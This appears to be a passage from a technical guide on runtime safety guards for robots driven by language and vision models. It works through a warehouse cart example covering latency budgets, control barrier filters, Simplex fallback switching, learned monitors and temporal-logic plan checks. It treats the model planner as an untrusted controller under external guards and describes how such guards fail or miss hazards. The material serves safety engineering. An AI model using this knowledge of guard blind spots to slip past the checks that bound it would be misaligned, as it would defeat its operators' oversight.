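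For a language model, a time limit is also a limit on how much it can write. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) limits its reactive agents to a number of tokens they can finish before the environment next changes. Tokens are the pieces of text a model produces one after another. A model that writes 100 tokens per second can produce at most 50 in half a second, and fewer when reading the question takes up some of that time. That is enough for a verdict and a short reason, but not a long chain of reasoning.

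### Processor load

A check that is fast enough for a single call can still fall behind if the agent calls it too often. The calls per second multiplied by the seconds per call must stay below the number of available processors. A check that takes 0.12 s and runs in a 20 Hz loop needs 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 processors. A single processor can finish only about eight calls per second, so about 12 more pile up every second and each verdict is later than the last. The designer can run the check less often, call it only when something changes, or buy more hardware. Three processors would keep up with the loop, but each verdict would still arrive 0.12 s after its call.

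All the checks on one processor share its capacity, so their loads add up, and it's unwise to fill the processor completely. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where calls arrive at random and vary in length, the average time to get an answer is the average time per call divided by the unused share of capacity. A check that averages 0.12 s of processing takes 0.24 s on average at 50% load and 1.2 s at 90% load. Calls of fixed length at fixed intervals avoid this queue, which is one reason engineers prefer them for safety functions.

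A check that runs in series with the agent also slows the agent. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) adds a language model that rewords the instructions to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions directly into robot movements. On one graphics processor, the action model alone could replan 14.7 times per second. Adding the language model reduced this to 3.6 times per second, a delay of about 0.2 s per step, most of it from generating text. A guard that writes out a verdict before every movement would probably have a similar effect. The paper proposes training a smaller model to do the same job, reusing earlier outputs, or updating the language less often than the movements. All three remedies apply to guards too, although a reused verdict is only as reliable as the data it was based on.

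Blocking checks, which must finish before the action may start, visibly delay a robot. *LiveVLN* (2026) measured a navigating robot that stopped to wait for its model whenever it ran out of instructions. The robot spent 30.5% of its time waiting, and 94.9% of inference rounds produced stop-and-go motion.

The fast and slow parts may also compete for computing time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* proposes AgileThinker, in which a planning thread runs continuously and a reactive thread joins it only near the end of each time step. Starting the reactive thread earlier lets it respond better to what has just happened, but gives it less of the planner's reasoning to use. A guard that must never wait should have its own processor, so that a long planning call cannot delay it.

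### What a summary leaves out

The cart's scanner might measure 1,000 distances in each sweep, or 50,000 per second at 50 Hz. A language model cannot read numbers at that rate, so a program condenses them into something like "person ahead, about 2 metres". This leaves out which way the person is moving and whether a second person is behind the first. If the program rounds to the nearest metre, the person may be only 1.5 metres away, which cuts the time limit from 0.83 s to 0.5 s. That is too short for the vision model, which takes 0.6 s to react.

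By Ray's theorem on information, replacing the raw data with a summary can never improve the best possible guard and may make it worse. A designer should therefore write the summary to suit the rule the guard enforces, and round distances down so that any error makes the guard more cautious.

*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) suggests matching sensors to layers. Cameras and laser scanners, whose data carry a lot of meaning, suit the decision-making layer. Combinations of sensors that track position suit the layer that plans the path. Gyroscopes and accelerometers, which produce a few simple numbers very quickly, suit the fastest layer. The match is looser for safety checks, because the cart's reactive layer needs a laser scanner, though only for the nearest distance it measures.

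### How old the data may be

A model's information about its surroundings goes out of date while it reasons. In *DrivingBench*, the median time to a new driving command ranged from 4.9 s for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 s for Anthropic's Fable. When Astra drove, the car travelled a median of about 4 m between the capture of the last image the model saw and the acceptance of its command. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) points out that, for robots among pedestrians, a manoeuvre that is safe when the reasoning starts may be unsafe by the time the answer arrives.

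The agent often acts on data that is older than the model's answering time, because it keeps using each answer until the next one replaces it. If the cart's planner takes 3 s and restarts as soon as it finishes, the cart may be acting on a picture that is almost 6 s old, taken up to 9 m back. If a hazard appears just after a picture is taken, it may also be 3 s before the next picture and another 3 s before the verdict. The 5.25 m in the table therefore applies only if the check starts as soon as the person comes into view. Otherwise the stopping distance can reach 9.75 m.

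How long a guard can rely on a fact depends on how fast the fact changes. If a guard can tolerate an error of 0.4 m in the position of someone walking at 1.6 m/s, it can use that position for 0.25 s. The cart's load changes only at the loading bay, so a flag set there stays valid for the whole trip. The designer can give every fact a time stamp and an expiry time, and make the guard treat expired facts as unknown. When the load flag is unknown, the guard should assume the cart is carrying solvent.

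Tests can easily miss the effect of old data. The simulator in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) treats the vision-language model as an oracle whose answers arrive late, and the paper acknowledges that this simplification can't reproduce how a real scene drifts. Many language-model agents have only worked in settings where nothing happens until they answer. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) reports that current agents do badly even in simple environments that keep moving, and proposes training them under gradually increasing time pressure. Such training may teach a model to answer sooner, but the designer still has to measure when its answers arrive.

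### Splitting one problem between layers

Matni and colleagues also explain in general how a layered controller arises. They start with the single problem of controlling the machine so that it completes the task and never leaves the set of safe states. This is usually too hard to solve at once, so they split it into three layers. The top layer chooses a sequence of regions to visit, on the assumption that the machine can follow it. The middle layer turns the regions into a path, using a simplified model of how the machine moves. The bottom layer keeps the machine on the path with simple feedback, which on a robot often updates more than 1,000 times per second.

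The split gives each layer its own copy of the machine's position and no longer requires the copies to match exactly, so the planned position can differ from the real one. To allow for this, Matni and colleagues shrink the safe set used in planning by the largest error the bottom layer can make. In their example, a small robot can stray up to 0.05 units from its path, so the planner has to keep the path that much further inside the boundary. Similarly, if the cart can stray 10 centimetres, its planned route must stay at least 10 centimetres outside a closed zone. A check on the plan that ignores this margin can approve a route from which the cart strays into the zone.

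The framework doesn't settle how many layers a machine should have or what information they should exchange. Matni and colleagues call both open questions.

### Speed against accuracy

There is, however, a theorem about the kind of disturbance each layer handles best. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, studied how people on mountain bikes stay on a trail with slow eyes and imprecise reflexes. In their model, *x* is the rider's distance from the middle of the trail. At each time step a disturbance *w*, of size at most 1, pushes the rider sideways, and a correction *u* pushes back:

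*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *w*(*t*) + *u*(*t*).

The correction has two limits. It comes late, and it can carry only *R* bits per step, so the controller has 2^*R* different corrections to choose from. Let *T* be the delay less the warning time, both counted in steps. Whatever the controller does, the worst-case error is then at least

max(0, *T*) + 1/(2^*R* − 1).

The first term accounts for delay. If the correction arrives *T* steps late, the disturbance can push in the same direction *T* times before anything opposes it. With enough warning, *T* is zero or negative and the term disappears.

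The second term is the error caused by coarse corrections. Suppose there is no delay and the controller can keep the error within *e*. The next push widens the range of possible positions to *e* + 1 on either side. With 2^*R* corrections to choose from, the controller can divide this range into 2^*R* equal parts and shift each part to the middle, which leaves an error of (*e* + 1)/2^*R*. Setting this equal to *e* gives the smallest error bound the controller can maintain, *e* = 1/(2^*R* − 1). Each extra bit roughly halves this term, while each extra step of delay adds a full unit to the total error.

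The table applies the bound to a fast, coarse loop and a slow, precise one.

| Loop | No warning | Ten steps' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fast: 1 step of delay, 1 bit | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Slow: 10 steps of delay, 10 bits | 10 + 0.001 ≈ 10 | 0 + 0.001 = 0.001 |

The fast loop is five times better without warning, but the slow loop is 1,000 times better when there are ten steps of warning. A second version of the bound, for the average squared error, has the same delay term and a second term of 1/(2^(2*R*) − 1).

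In a machine that tips over by itself, delay costs much more. Matni and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a system in which the error is multiplied by *a* at every step even if nothing pushes it. For a positive delay, the smallest possible worst-case error is

1 + |*a*| + |*a*|² + … + |*a*|^(*T* − 1) + |*a*|^*T*/(2^*R* − |*a*|),

and if |*a*| is 2^*R* or more, no controller can keep the error bounded. With *a* = 1 the formula reduces to the earlier bound. With *a* = 1.5 and no warning, the fast loop's error rises from 2 to 4 and the slow loop's from 10 to 113. A wheeled cart stays upright when its controller is late, but a walking robot may not.

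### Combining a fast loop with a slow one

Nerves trade speed against information because a nerve of a given thickness can hold either many thin fibres, which carry more information, or a few thick ones, which are faster. The nerve from the eye has about a million thin fibres, and the visual loop takes about 100 milliseconds. The nerve from the balance organ has about 20,000 thicker fibres, and its loop takes about 10 milliseconds. As a result, a hand waved in front of a still head blurs at one or two movements per second, but a still hand stays sharp when the head shakes at up to about 20 movements per second.

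Nakahira and colleagues let a fast loop deal with bumps, which the rider feels only on hitting them, and a slow loop deal with bends, which the rider can see coming. Let the bumps be at most ε times the size of the bends, the fast loop have a delay of *D* steps and *r* bits, and the slow loop have *R* bits and enough warning to cover its delay. The worst-case error is at least

ε × (*D* + 1/(2^*r* − 1)) + 1/(2^*R* − 1),

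and some controller achieves it. With bumps as large as bends, a fast loop for the bumps and a slow one for the bends give 2 + 0.001, or about 2. Two fast loops would give 3 and two slow ones about 10. The advantage comes from making the layers different, which Nakahira and colleagues call a diversity-enabled sweet spot. Sarma, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Feedback in Biological Control*, add that no other arrangement of controllers does better in this model.

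Two driving experiments with four participants support the model. Each participant turned a gaming wheel to keep a cursor on a winding trail that scrolled down a screen. In the first experiment, they drove with bumps only (half-second pushes from a motor in the wheel), with bends only, and with both. If the layers work separately, the error with both should equal the sum of the other two errors. The sum had a correlation of 0.57 with the measured error and did not differ significantly from it. This support is modest, because that correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation and a test on four people could easily miss a difference.

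The second experiment tested the two terms of the bound. The software changed the timing (delaying the steering by up to 0.4 s or showing the trail up to 0.8 s earlier), limited the steering to between 1 and 7 bits, or did both. The error with both limits was approximately the sum of the errors from each alone, as the bound predicts.

The participants sat still in a chair, so the bumps did not shake their view of the trail. Bumps on a real bike would shake it, and Nakahira and colleagues accept that the errors might then no longer add together. Similarly, when a cart jolts over a door sill, the image its slow layer is reading may blur.

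### Which layer gets which hazard

These results suggest that monitors for hazards that come without warning should go in the fast layer, while monitors for hazards the agent can foresee may go in the slow one. The theorem concerns control loops that repeatedly correct a continuous error, so it extends to monitors only by analogy and doesn't prove this rule.

The analogy is weak in several places. A control loop can make up for a bad correction at the next step, but a guard can't undo a collision between the cart and a person. The two loops' commands add together, whereas a guard overrides the planner. A language model that thinks for ten times as long doesn't gain ten times as many bits of accuracy, and may still be wrong about what a notice means. The first term, in which warning time cancels delay, carries over best. For the cart, the stopping-distance calculation leads to the same conclusion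 without the theorem.

The designer can now add time limits to the cart's hazards.

| Hazard | Warning | Time available for a check | Layer that is fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person steps out | 2 m of view | At most 0.83 s, and less if the person keeps walking | Reactive layer |
| Closed zone | The notice is on record before the trip, and the boundary is on the map | Until departure for the notice; braking must start in time to stop short of the boundary | Planner for the notice, reactive layer for the boundary |
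| Solvent near welding | The load and route are known before the trip | Until departure | Planner |
| Door | The request can wait | Several seconds, as long as the cart can stand at the door | Program that sends the request |

A notice that the cart first sees on the way is harder to assign to a layer. Only the planner can understand it, and at full speed the cart would have to see it from at least 5.25 m away for the planner to respond in time. At a corner where the cart can see only 2 m ahead, the planner would respond too late, and the reactive layer, which is fast enough, can't understand the notice.

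## Placing guards in the fast layer

A guard in the reactive layer has only a few milliseconds per cycle, so the designer has to reduce its rule to arithmetic or a table lookup beforehand. Three common ways to do this are a compiled rule check that allows or blocks each command, a safety filter that changes the command as little as possible, and a Simplex switch that hands control to a trusted controller.

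### Compiling rules into checks

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns written safety instructions into rule checks for laboratory robots. A language model translates each instruction before the robot starts work, and no language model runs while the robot is moving. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, the translation has six fields: the type of rule (chemical incompatibility), the substances, the actions it covers (pour, transfer and mix), the condition to test (whether the destination already holds an incompatible substance), the severity, and the response (block).

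A compiler picks a ready-made check from a library based on the type of rule, then fills in the substances and any thresholds. It rejects a translation that fits no check in the library. At each control step, the guard selects the checks that cover the proposed action and evaluates them against a running record of what each container holds. It then passes, modifies or blocks the action.

Most of the errors come from the translation. The translator reproduced the exact condition only 23% of the time when the instructions came from a type of document it had not been trained on. It was better at identifying which actions a rule covers, and that alone prevented much of the harm. With an untuned language model as the translator, 39.5% of simulated episodes contained an unsafe event, compared with 23.8% for the best trained version. Since the translation happens in advance, a person can correct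 it before the robot moves.

Yang and colleagues also replayed 70 dangerous scenarios and 30 harmless ones. The trained translator's checks caught 41 of the dangerous scenarios. Checks compiled from correct, human-written translations caught 54, with four false alarms. The other 16 needed types of check that the library lacked, such as tracking the heat from a reaction, so no translation would have helped.

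In live simulation, the guard intervened in fewer than 0.5% of control steps and did not reduce task success. The guard itself counted the violations in those runs, so the count leaves out any it missed. A separate test used a pouring task with a deliberately weak controller, and scored every run afterwards against the compiled rules. The full guard reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. A simple filter on position and speed, with no knowledge of chemistry, reduced them to 0.9 by itself. All of these tests were in simulation.

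### Safety filters that make the smallest correction

A rule check that only blocks is too crude for driving, where a slightly slower command is often safe. A safety filter finds that command with a control barrier function, written *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the machine. The function is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter requires the command *u* to satisfy

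d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*(*x*),

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of *h* on the right-hand side.) Far from the boundary, *h* is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, *h* is zero and may not fall at all. Even if the machine always uses the full allowance, *h* shrinks as e<sup>−γ*t*</sup> and never reaches zero.

As *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) explains, *h* qualifies as a control barrier function only if some available command satisfies the inequality in every safe state. The cart's distance *d* from an obstacle therefore doesn't qualify. At 1.5 m/s and 10 cm from a wall, *d* is still positive, but no command can prevent the crash. A better choice is the distance left over after full braking,

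*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*),

with speed *v* and braking rate *b* as in the stopping-distance formula. If the command is an acceleration *a*, then *d* falls at rate *v* and *v* rises at rate *a*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *va*/*b*. Putting this into the inequality gives

*a* ≤ *b*(γ*h*/*v* − 1).

Full braking, *a* = −*b*, satisfies this whenever *h* is zero or more, so the filter always has at least one command to choose. With γ = 2 per second, the limits at 1.5 m/s are as follows.

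| Distance to obstacle | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.25 m | 1.0 m/s² |
| 1.50 m | 0.75 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 1.125 m | 0.375 m | −0.75 m/s² (half braking) |
| 0.75 m | 0 | −1.5 m/s² (full braking) |

When the cart can also steer, many commands may satisfy the inequality. The filter then solves the optimisation problem given in *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026):

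minimise ½‖*u* − *u*<sub>plan</sub>‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*(*x*),

where *u*<sub>plan</sub> is the command from the untrusted controller. If *u*<sub>plan</sub> already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise it adds just enough correction, in the direction that raises d*h*/d*t* most efficiently, to satisfy the inequality exactly. For a single inequality this has a simple closed formula. With several, the filter solves a small quadratic program (a problem with a squared cost and linear limits) in every cycle.

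Solving this program is fast only for machines whose motion depends linearly on the command. For others the problem is much harder, and the solving time is difficult to bound. The program may also have no solution. If the floor is wet and the brakes work at only half their normal rate, the last row of the table requires a command that the cart cannot carry out. For machines with linear dynamics, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that a designer can run in advance to certify a region where safety rules and motor limits never conflict. Outside such a region, the cart needs a default, such as full braking, for when the solver fails or runs late. The inequality also applies to a single instant, while the cart holds each command for 20 milliseconds, so the designer has to add a small margin.

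### When to switch to the fallback

A Simplex guard leaves the command unchanged until it switches to the fallback. To set the switching rule, the designer first works out which states are recoverable, meaning states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. For the cart, a state is recoverable if *d* is at least *v*²/(2*b*).

The guard must switch to the fallback before the cart leaves this set, because after that the fallback can't save it. Since the guard can't act between checks, at each check it must consider the worst command that the untrusted controller could give before the next check. If even that command would leave the cart in a recoverable state, the guard can wait; otherwise, it must switch immediately. If the cart starts in a recoverable state, this rule keeps it recoverable from one check to the next.

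For a cart approaching an obstacle, the worst command is to accelerate as hard as possible, at *a*<sub>max</sub>. Over a monitoring period τ, the cart covers *v*τ + *a*<sub>max</sub>τ²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *a*<sub>max</sub>τ, from which it must still be able to brake. The guard switches when the distance to the obstacle is less than

*d*<sub>switch</sub> = *v*τ + *a*<sub>max</sub>τ²/2 + (*v* + *a*<sub>max</sub>τ)²/(2*b*).

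The cart's motors can accelerate it at 1 m/s².

| Monitoring period | Travel before the next check | Braking distance | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 0.03 m | 0.77 m | 0.80 m |
| 0.05 s | 0.08 m | 0.80 m | 0.88 m |
| 0.6 s | 1.08 m | 1.47 m | 2.55 m |

The first row covers only the wait between checks. The second is more realistic for the reactive layer because it includes the full 50 milliseconds from sensing to braking. The last row rules out the small vision model at the corners, because 2.55 m is more than the 2 m of clear view. The model had seemed just fast enough on the assumption that the cart would hold its speed. With 2 m of clear view and a possible acceleration of 1 m/s², the longest acceptable period is 0.44 s.

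*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses the same reasoning to derive the safe following distance. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the rear car may do anything during its response time, so the rule assumes that it accelerates as hard as it can and then brakes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies these distance rules.

A moving obstacle requires extra distance, as in the ISO formula. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) adds the distance the obstacle can cover while the robot brakes. For someone walking towards the cart, this raises the required distance from 0.80 m to about 2.45 m.

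A guard that receives each command before the motors do can be less cautious, because it can predict that command's effect. A simpler option is to shrink the recoverable set by the distance the machine can travel in one period. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They simulated their fallback, a simple path follower, about 1.2 million times. Among the states from which it reliably recovered, they took the largest deviation to be 0.681 m. The robot can move 0.05 m in one period, so the guard switches to the fallback at 0.631 m.

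They tested this guard on a badly trained neural controller that strayed up to 2.75 m from a square track without it. With the guard, the largest deviation was 0.936 m, which is within the limit but well above 0.681 m because the track had sharper turns than the simulated paths. The reliability of a recoverable set estimated by simulation therefore depends on which cases are simulated.

### Several fallbacks on a real robot

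The choice of fallback also limits the untrusted controller's freedom. A slow path follower can recover from more states, but a faster one returns to the path sooner. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the guard two fallbacks, with target speeds of 1 m/s and 1.5 m/s.

Most of the computation happens in advance. For each fallback and each range of path curvature, a program computes the states from which the robot provably returns to the path without straying more than 1 m. This takes about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. While the robot is driving, the guard estimates the range of curvatures ahead and keeps only the states recoverable for all of them. It then predicts where the proposed command will take the robot. If either fallback could recover from there, the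 command goes through. Otherwise, the guard switches to the fallback it approved in the previous cycle. During recovery, it may change to the faster fallback, and it returns control once the robot is close to the path.

The team tested the guard by reversing the untrusted controller's steering. In an idealised simulation, predicting one period (0.05 s) ahead kept the robot within 1 m of the path in all 4,000 runs. With two fallbacks, the guard let the robot drift 0.44 m on average before switching, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with each fallback alone, so the untrusted controller had slightly more freedom.

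On the real robot, the one-period prediction failed badly.

| Prediction horizon | Largest deviation on the real robot | Interventions in which the robot left the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 27 of 48 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 36 of 58 |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m | 3 of 129 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 0 of 70 |

The model used to compute the sets leaves out wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits, and the longer horizon compensated for these omissions. All three failures at 0.5 s occurred with the pair of fallbacks. Each fallback alone stayed within the limit, so the added switching caused failures that did not occur in the idealised simulation. The 0.75 s horizon was also tuned to one robot and is not backed by a proof. A designer who derives a switching distance from a formula, as with the cart's 0.80 m, should expect to increase it after tests on the real machine.

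Over 81,749 cycles of 50 milliseconds each, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

### A learned monitor that runs alongside the action

All of these guards need someone to write down what is unsafe. A trained monitor can instead learn what normal progress looks like. *VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for vision-language-action models. These models often produce a batch of up to 50 movements and carry them out without using new camera images. If an object slips during the batch, the robot continues with movements that no longer fit the scene.

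The monitor is a network of about 40 million parameters, trained on demonstrations of successful tasks. It uses the current image and movement to predict how the image features should change over the next few steps, then compares the prediction with the actual change. A step counts as abnormal if its mismatch is far above the median of the last 15. After five abnormal steps in a row, the monitor discards the rest of the current batch of movements and requests a new one, steering the new movements to correct the drift.

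Each check takes 27 milliseconds on average but adds only 0.008 milliseconds of waiting, because it runs while the robot carries out the current movement. The reaction time is much longer. The robot makes ten movements per second, so the five-step rule lets it continue for about 400 milliseconds after the first abnormal step, during which the cart would travel 0.6 m. Computing a new batch takes roughly another 240 milliseconds. Even when a check runs in parallel, the designer still has to count its full delay in the reaction-time budget.

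The monitor raised the success rate over nine tasks with a real robot arm from 55.6% to 73.3%. The largest gain, from 40% to 68.3%, was on tasks in which a person moved the object or the target partway through. In simulation, the steering added more than the detector. A robot that requested a new batch at regular intervals succeeded 61.3% of the time. Requesting one when the monitor detected drift raised this to 62.4%, and adding the steering raised it to 67.1%.

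VLA-Corrector detects task errors but provides no safety guarantee. An arm that smoothly moves solvent towards a flame may match the predicted images. The monitor could replace a stale plan on the cart, but the cart would still need a separate collision guard.

### How fast guards fail

**Rapid switching.** Near the boundary of the safe set, small changes in a sensor reading can turn a guard on and off repeatedly. The log fills with short interventions, the machine jerks, and its motors wear out faster. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it. For their pendulum, Nesti and colleagues use an index that reaches 1 at the edge of the recoverable set. Their guard takes control at 1 and returns it only below 0.1. The cart's guard could similarly brake at 0.88 m and release the brakes only when there is 1.5 m of clear floor.

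Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands gradually, but they may cancel out. If the planner steers left around a pillar and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture sends the agent straight into it.

A guard with too small a safe set is too cautious. It runs the fallback much of the time even when nothing dangerous is near, or stops the agent altogether. After each switch, the 2025 guard by Jäger and colleagues kept control for at least 12.45 s, the longest recovery time in their simulations. On the square track, this helped reduce the badly trained controller's average speed from 0.81 to 0.50 m/s. Nesti and colleagues kept their rover's side zones small because wider ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor 2 m wide.

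A safety filter can also leave an agent stuck in a safe place. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points and also endless loops. If the cart's goal is directly behind a pillar, the filter removes the forward part of the command. No sideways part remains, so the cart stops in front of the pillar without logging a fault. A timer that reports a lack of progress to the planner would reveal the problem.

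A sensor reading that falsely indicates danger makes the guard intervene for no visible reason. The 2026 robot made one such false switch when its planner replaced the path and the estimated curvature jumped. Its designers had already smoothed the estimate over a longer stretch of path to avoid false switches, which made it underestimate some sharp bends. A false reading of safety is worse because nothing reveals the error before the accident. Nesti and colleagues give their rover's guard only laser distances, which are more reliable than distances estimated from camera images. The guard also discards every laser point above the height of the rover, so on a cart with a tall load the same rule would miss an overhanging shelf.

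The switching distance can include a margin for known sensor error. If the scanner can be wrong by 5 cm, the cart should switch 5 cm earlier. If the scanner misses the obstacle completely, no margin helps, and the cart needs a different kind of sensor, such as a contact bumper.

A collision guard does not account for what objects are, so it will let the solvent pass the welder. The aisle is clear and the speed is normal, so every check succeeds and the log shows no problem. LabGuard's 16 uncovered scenarios are similar, since even perfect translations could not catch them. The guard's records will not reveal such gaps, so the designer has to find them by comparing the guard's rules with each hazard on the hazard list.

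### Passing limits down from the slow layer

The remedy is for the slow layer to pass down its conclusions as simple limits, such as a maximum speed or the outline of a closed zone. The closed-zone and solvent rules were already split this way. When the cart's load flag is set, the fast guard treats the edge of the area around the welding station as a wall. LabGuard does something similar when it turns written instructions into speed limits and workspace zones.

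The simplest way to combine limits is to apply the lowest speed cap and keep the cart out of every closed zone. The planner should be able to tighten the limits but not loosen them. If a misleading sign leads the planner to mark zone B as open, the fast guard should keep the zone closed until a trusted warehouse record confirms the change. Planner errors can then delay the cart but can't remove existing limits. The planner can still misread the original notice and fail to close a zone, and the fast guard can't detect that.

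Nesti and colleagues tested fixed limits of this kind against a simulated attack that doubled the neural network's speed commands, to as much as 2 m/s. The guard limited the rover to 1.5 m/s near the walls and to 1 m/s when it was closer still. The rover drove unsteadily but finished the course without a collision or a safety stop. Although this was a single run, the result follows from the design, because the attacker could reach the network but not the part of the computer that applied the limits.

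A cart needs distance to comply with a new limit. When a cap falls from 1.5 to 1.25 m/s, the cart needs about 0.23 m of braking, so the guard has to start slowing it before the corner. If the planner closes a zone when the cart is half a metre from the edge, the cart will cross that edge even under full braking. The planner should therefore send limits before the trip whenever it can.

A speed cap can also make a slower guard usable. If the motor controller enforces a limit of 1.5 m/s whatever the planner requests, the worst command the planner can give is to hold that speed, and the switching distance for a 0.6 s period falls from 2.55 m to 1.65 m. This is again less than the 2 m of view at the corner, so the vision model can serve as the guard there, at least for a person who stands still.

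The cart's fast guard now has four limits to enforce.

| Limit | Source | Action of the fast guard | If the information is missing or out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of stopping distance of any obstacle | The cart's own scanner | Brakes at 0.88 m, plus a margin for sensor error | Stops |
| At most 1.25 m/s at blind corners | Designer, marked on the map | Slows the cart before the corner | Applies the cap everywhere |
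| Stay out of closed zones | Planner, after reading the notice | Brakes before the boundary | Keeps the last known zones closed |
| Stay away from the welding station with a flammable load | Flag from the loading bay | Brakes before the boundary | Assumes that the load is flammable |

The door request is not in the table, because it involves no motion.

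## Placing guards on the planner's output

The fast guard checks only the next few metres of the cart's path. The designer needs a plan-level guard to check whether the steps of a plan are safe together. This guard examines the whole plan before the cart carries out any of it. The cart can stand at the loading bay for several seconds while the guard works, so time is seldom a problem. It is harder to guard against things the cart may do that the plan leaves out.

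### What only the whole plan reveals

Some rules concern the order of steps. For example, an airline's software agent must check that a passenger hasn't already flown before canceling the booking, though neither call looks wrong by itself. Other rules concern combined effects, such as the danger of carrying solvent past a welding station.

Cumulative limits also depend on the whole plan. Suppose the cart has 30% of its charge left, must keep 5% in reserve, and has to make three trips that use 12%, 9% and 8%. Any one of these trips would stay within the limit, but together they would leave only 1%. A guard that checked one trip at a time would approve the first two and refuse the third, when it was too late to arrange the work differently.

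A plan-level guard can check some rules that an action-level guard can't. An action-level guard checks each action just before it takes effect, and by Schneider's result, a guard can't make an agent act by stopping it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. A plan-level guard can reject any plan that writes a file and never reads it back.

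A series of safe steps can also make the task impossible to finish. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tests a simulated car with checkpoints, restricted regions and a fuel budget. Injected faults made the car's planner skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted region or use up its margin. Guards that checked only for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults. Tsai and Hariri's guard predicts where each command would lead over the next few steps, and rejects it if any predicted state is unsafe or rules out completing the mission. Over 108 runs per method, it raised the share of completed missions from 44% to 73%.

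The guard worked better when it looked several steps ahead. With a horizon of one step, the car completed 52% of its missions and switched to the fallback about 17 times per run. With four steps, it completed 72% and switched about five times, and longer horizons added almost nothing. However, the four-step guard also rejected 8% of workable commands in runs without faults. In every mission that still failed, the fallback had taken over but could not complete the mission. The fallback only slows the car and keeps it in lane, so it cannot return to a missed checkpoint, and a guard meant to protect the mission needs a fallback that can replan.

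### From a written rule to a verdict

Most plan-level guards follow the same procedure. The designer, usually with a language model's help, translates each rule into a form that a program can check. The guard links the terms in the rule to things in the current scene and checks the plan. If the plan breaks a rule, the guard reports the violation to the planner, which writes a new plan for the guard to check. *VeriPlan* (2025) applies this procedure to everyday scheduling. A language model translates the user's rules, and a model checker (a program that searches all possible runs of a system for a violation) tests the plan.

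Many systems write their rules in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. G *p* means that *p* holds at every step, and F *p* that it holds at some step. *p* U *q* means that *q* holds sooner or later and that *p* holds at every step until then. The cart's solvent rule can be written as

G(load → (¬weld U unload)).

Here "load" is true at a step where the cart takes on a flammable load, "weld" when it is at the welding station, and "unload" when it puts the load down. The rule therefore requires that whenever the cart takes on a flammable load, it stays away from the welding station until it has unloaded.

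Suppose a worker wants drum 7, which contains solvent, and the welders' scrap bin brought to the store room. The planner writes three steps.

| Step | load | weld | unload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load drum 7 at the loading bay | true | false | false |
| 2. Collect the scrap bin at the welding station | false | true | false |
| 3. Unload both in the store room | false | false | true |

At step 1, "load" is true, so ¬weld U unload must hold from that step on. The cart isn't at the welding station yet and hasn't unloaded, so the check continues to step 2. There, "weld" becomes true before "unload" does, so the plan fails. The guard reports that step 2 takes drum 7, loaded at step 1, to the welding station.

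The planner then swaps the first two steps. In the new plan, "load" is false at step 1, so the rule doesn't apply there. The cart loads the drum at step 2, away from the welding station, and unloads it at step 3, so the plan passes. A plan that ended with the drum still on board would fail, because *p* U *q* requires *q* to happen.

The violation report matters because it identifies what the planner should change. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), a deterministic logic checker gives the planner the reason its plan was unsafe, so it can repair the plan instead of just avoiding the task. A simulator can also do the checking. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026), a slow planner's plan replaces the fast controller in a grid game only after a simulation confirms that the plan is safe, feasible and complete.

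The check depends on accurate grounding, the link between the terms in the rule and things in the scene. For the cart, "flammable" has to refer to drum 7, which requires the warehouse records, and "welding station" has to refer to a region on the map. If the welders have moved to another bay and the map is out of date, the guard will correctly prove that the cart avoids the old bay, not the one where the welders now work.

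*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a robot safety system with an explicit grounding stage. A language model first lists the hazards in a command, considering the command alone, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving. SafeGate matches each hazard to a human-written template and fills in the objects involved. A fixed procedure then accepts the command, rejects it or asks for missing information. If a hazard matches no template, the robot can't proceed until someone writes one.

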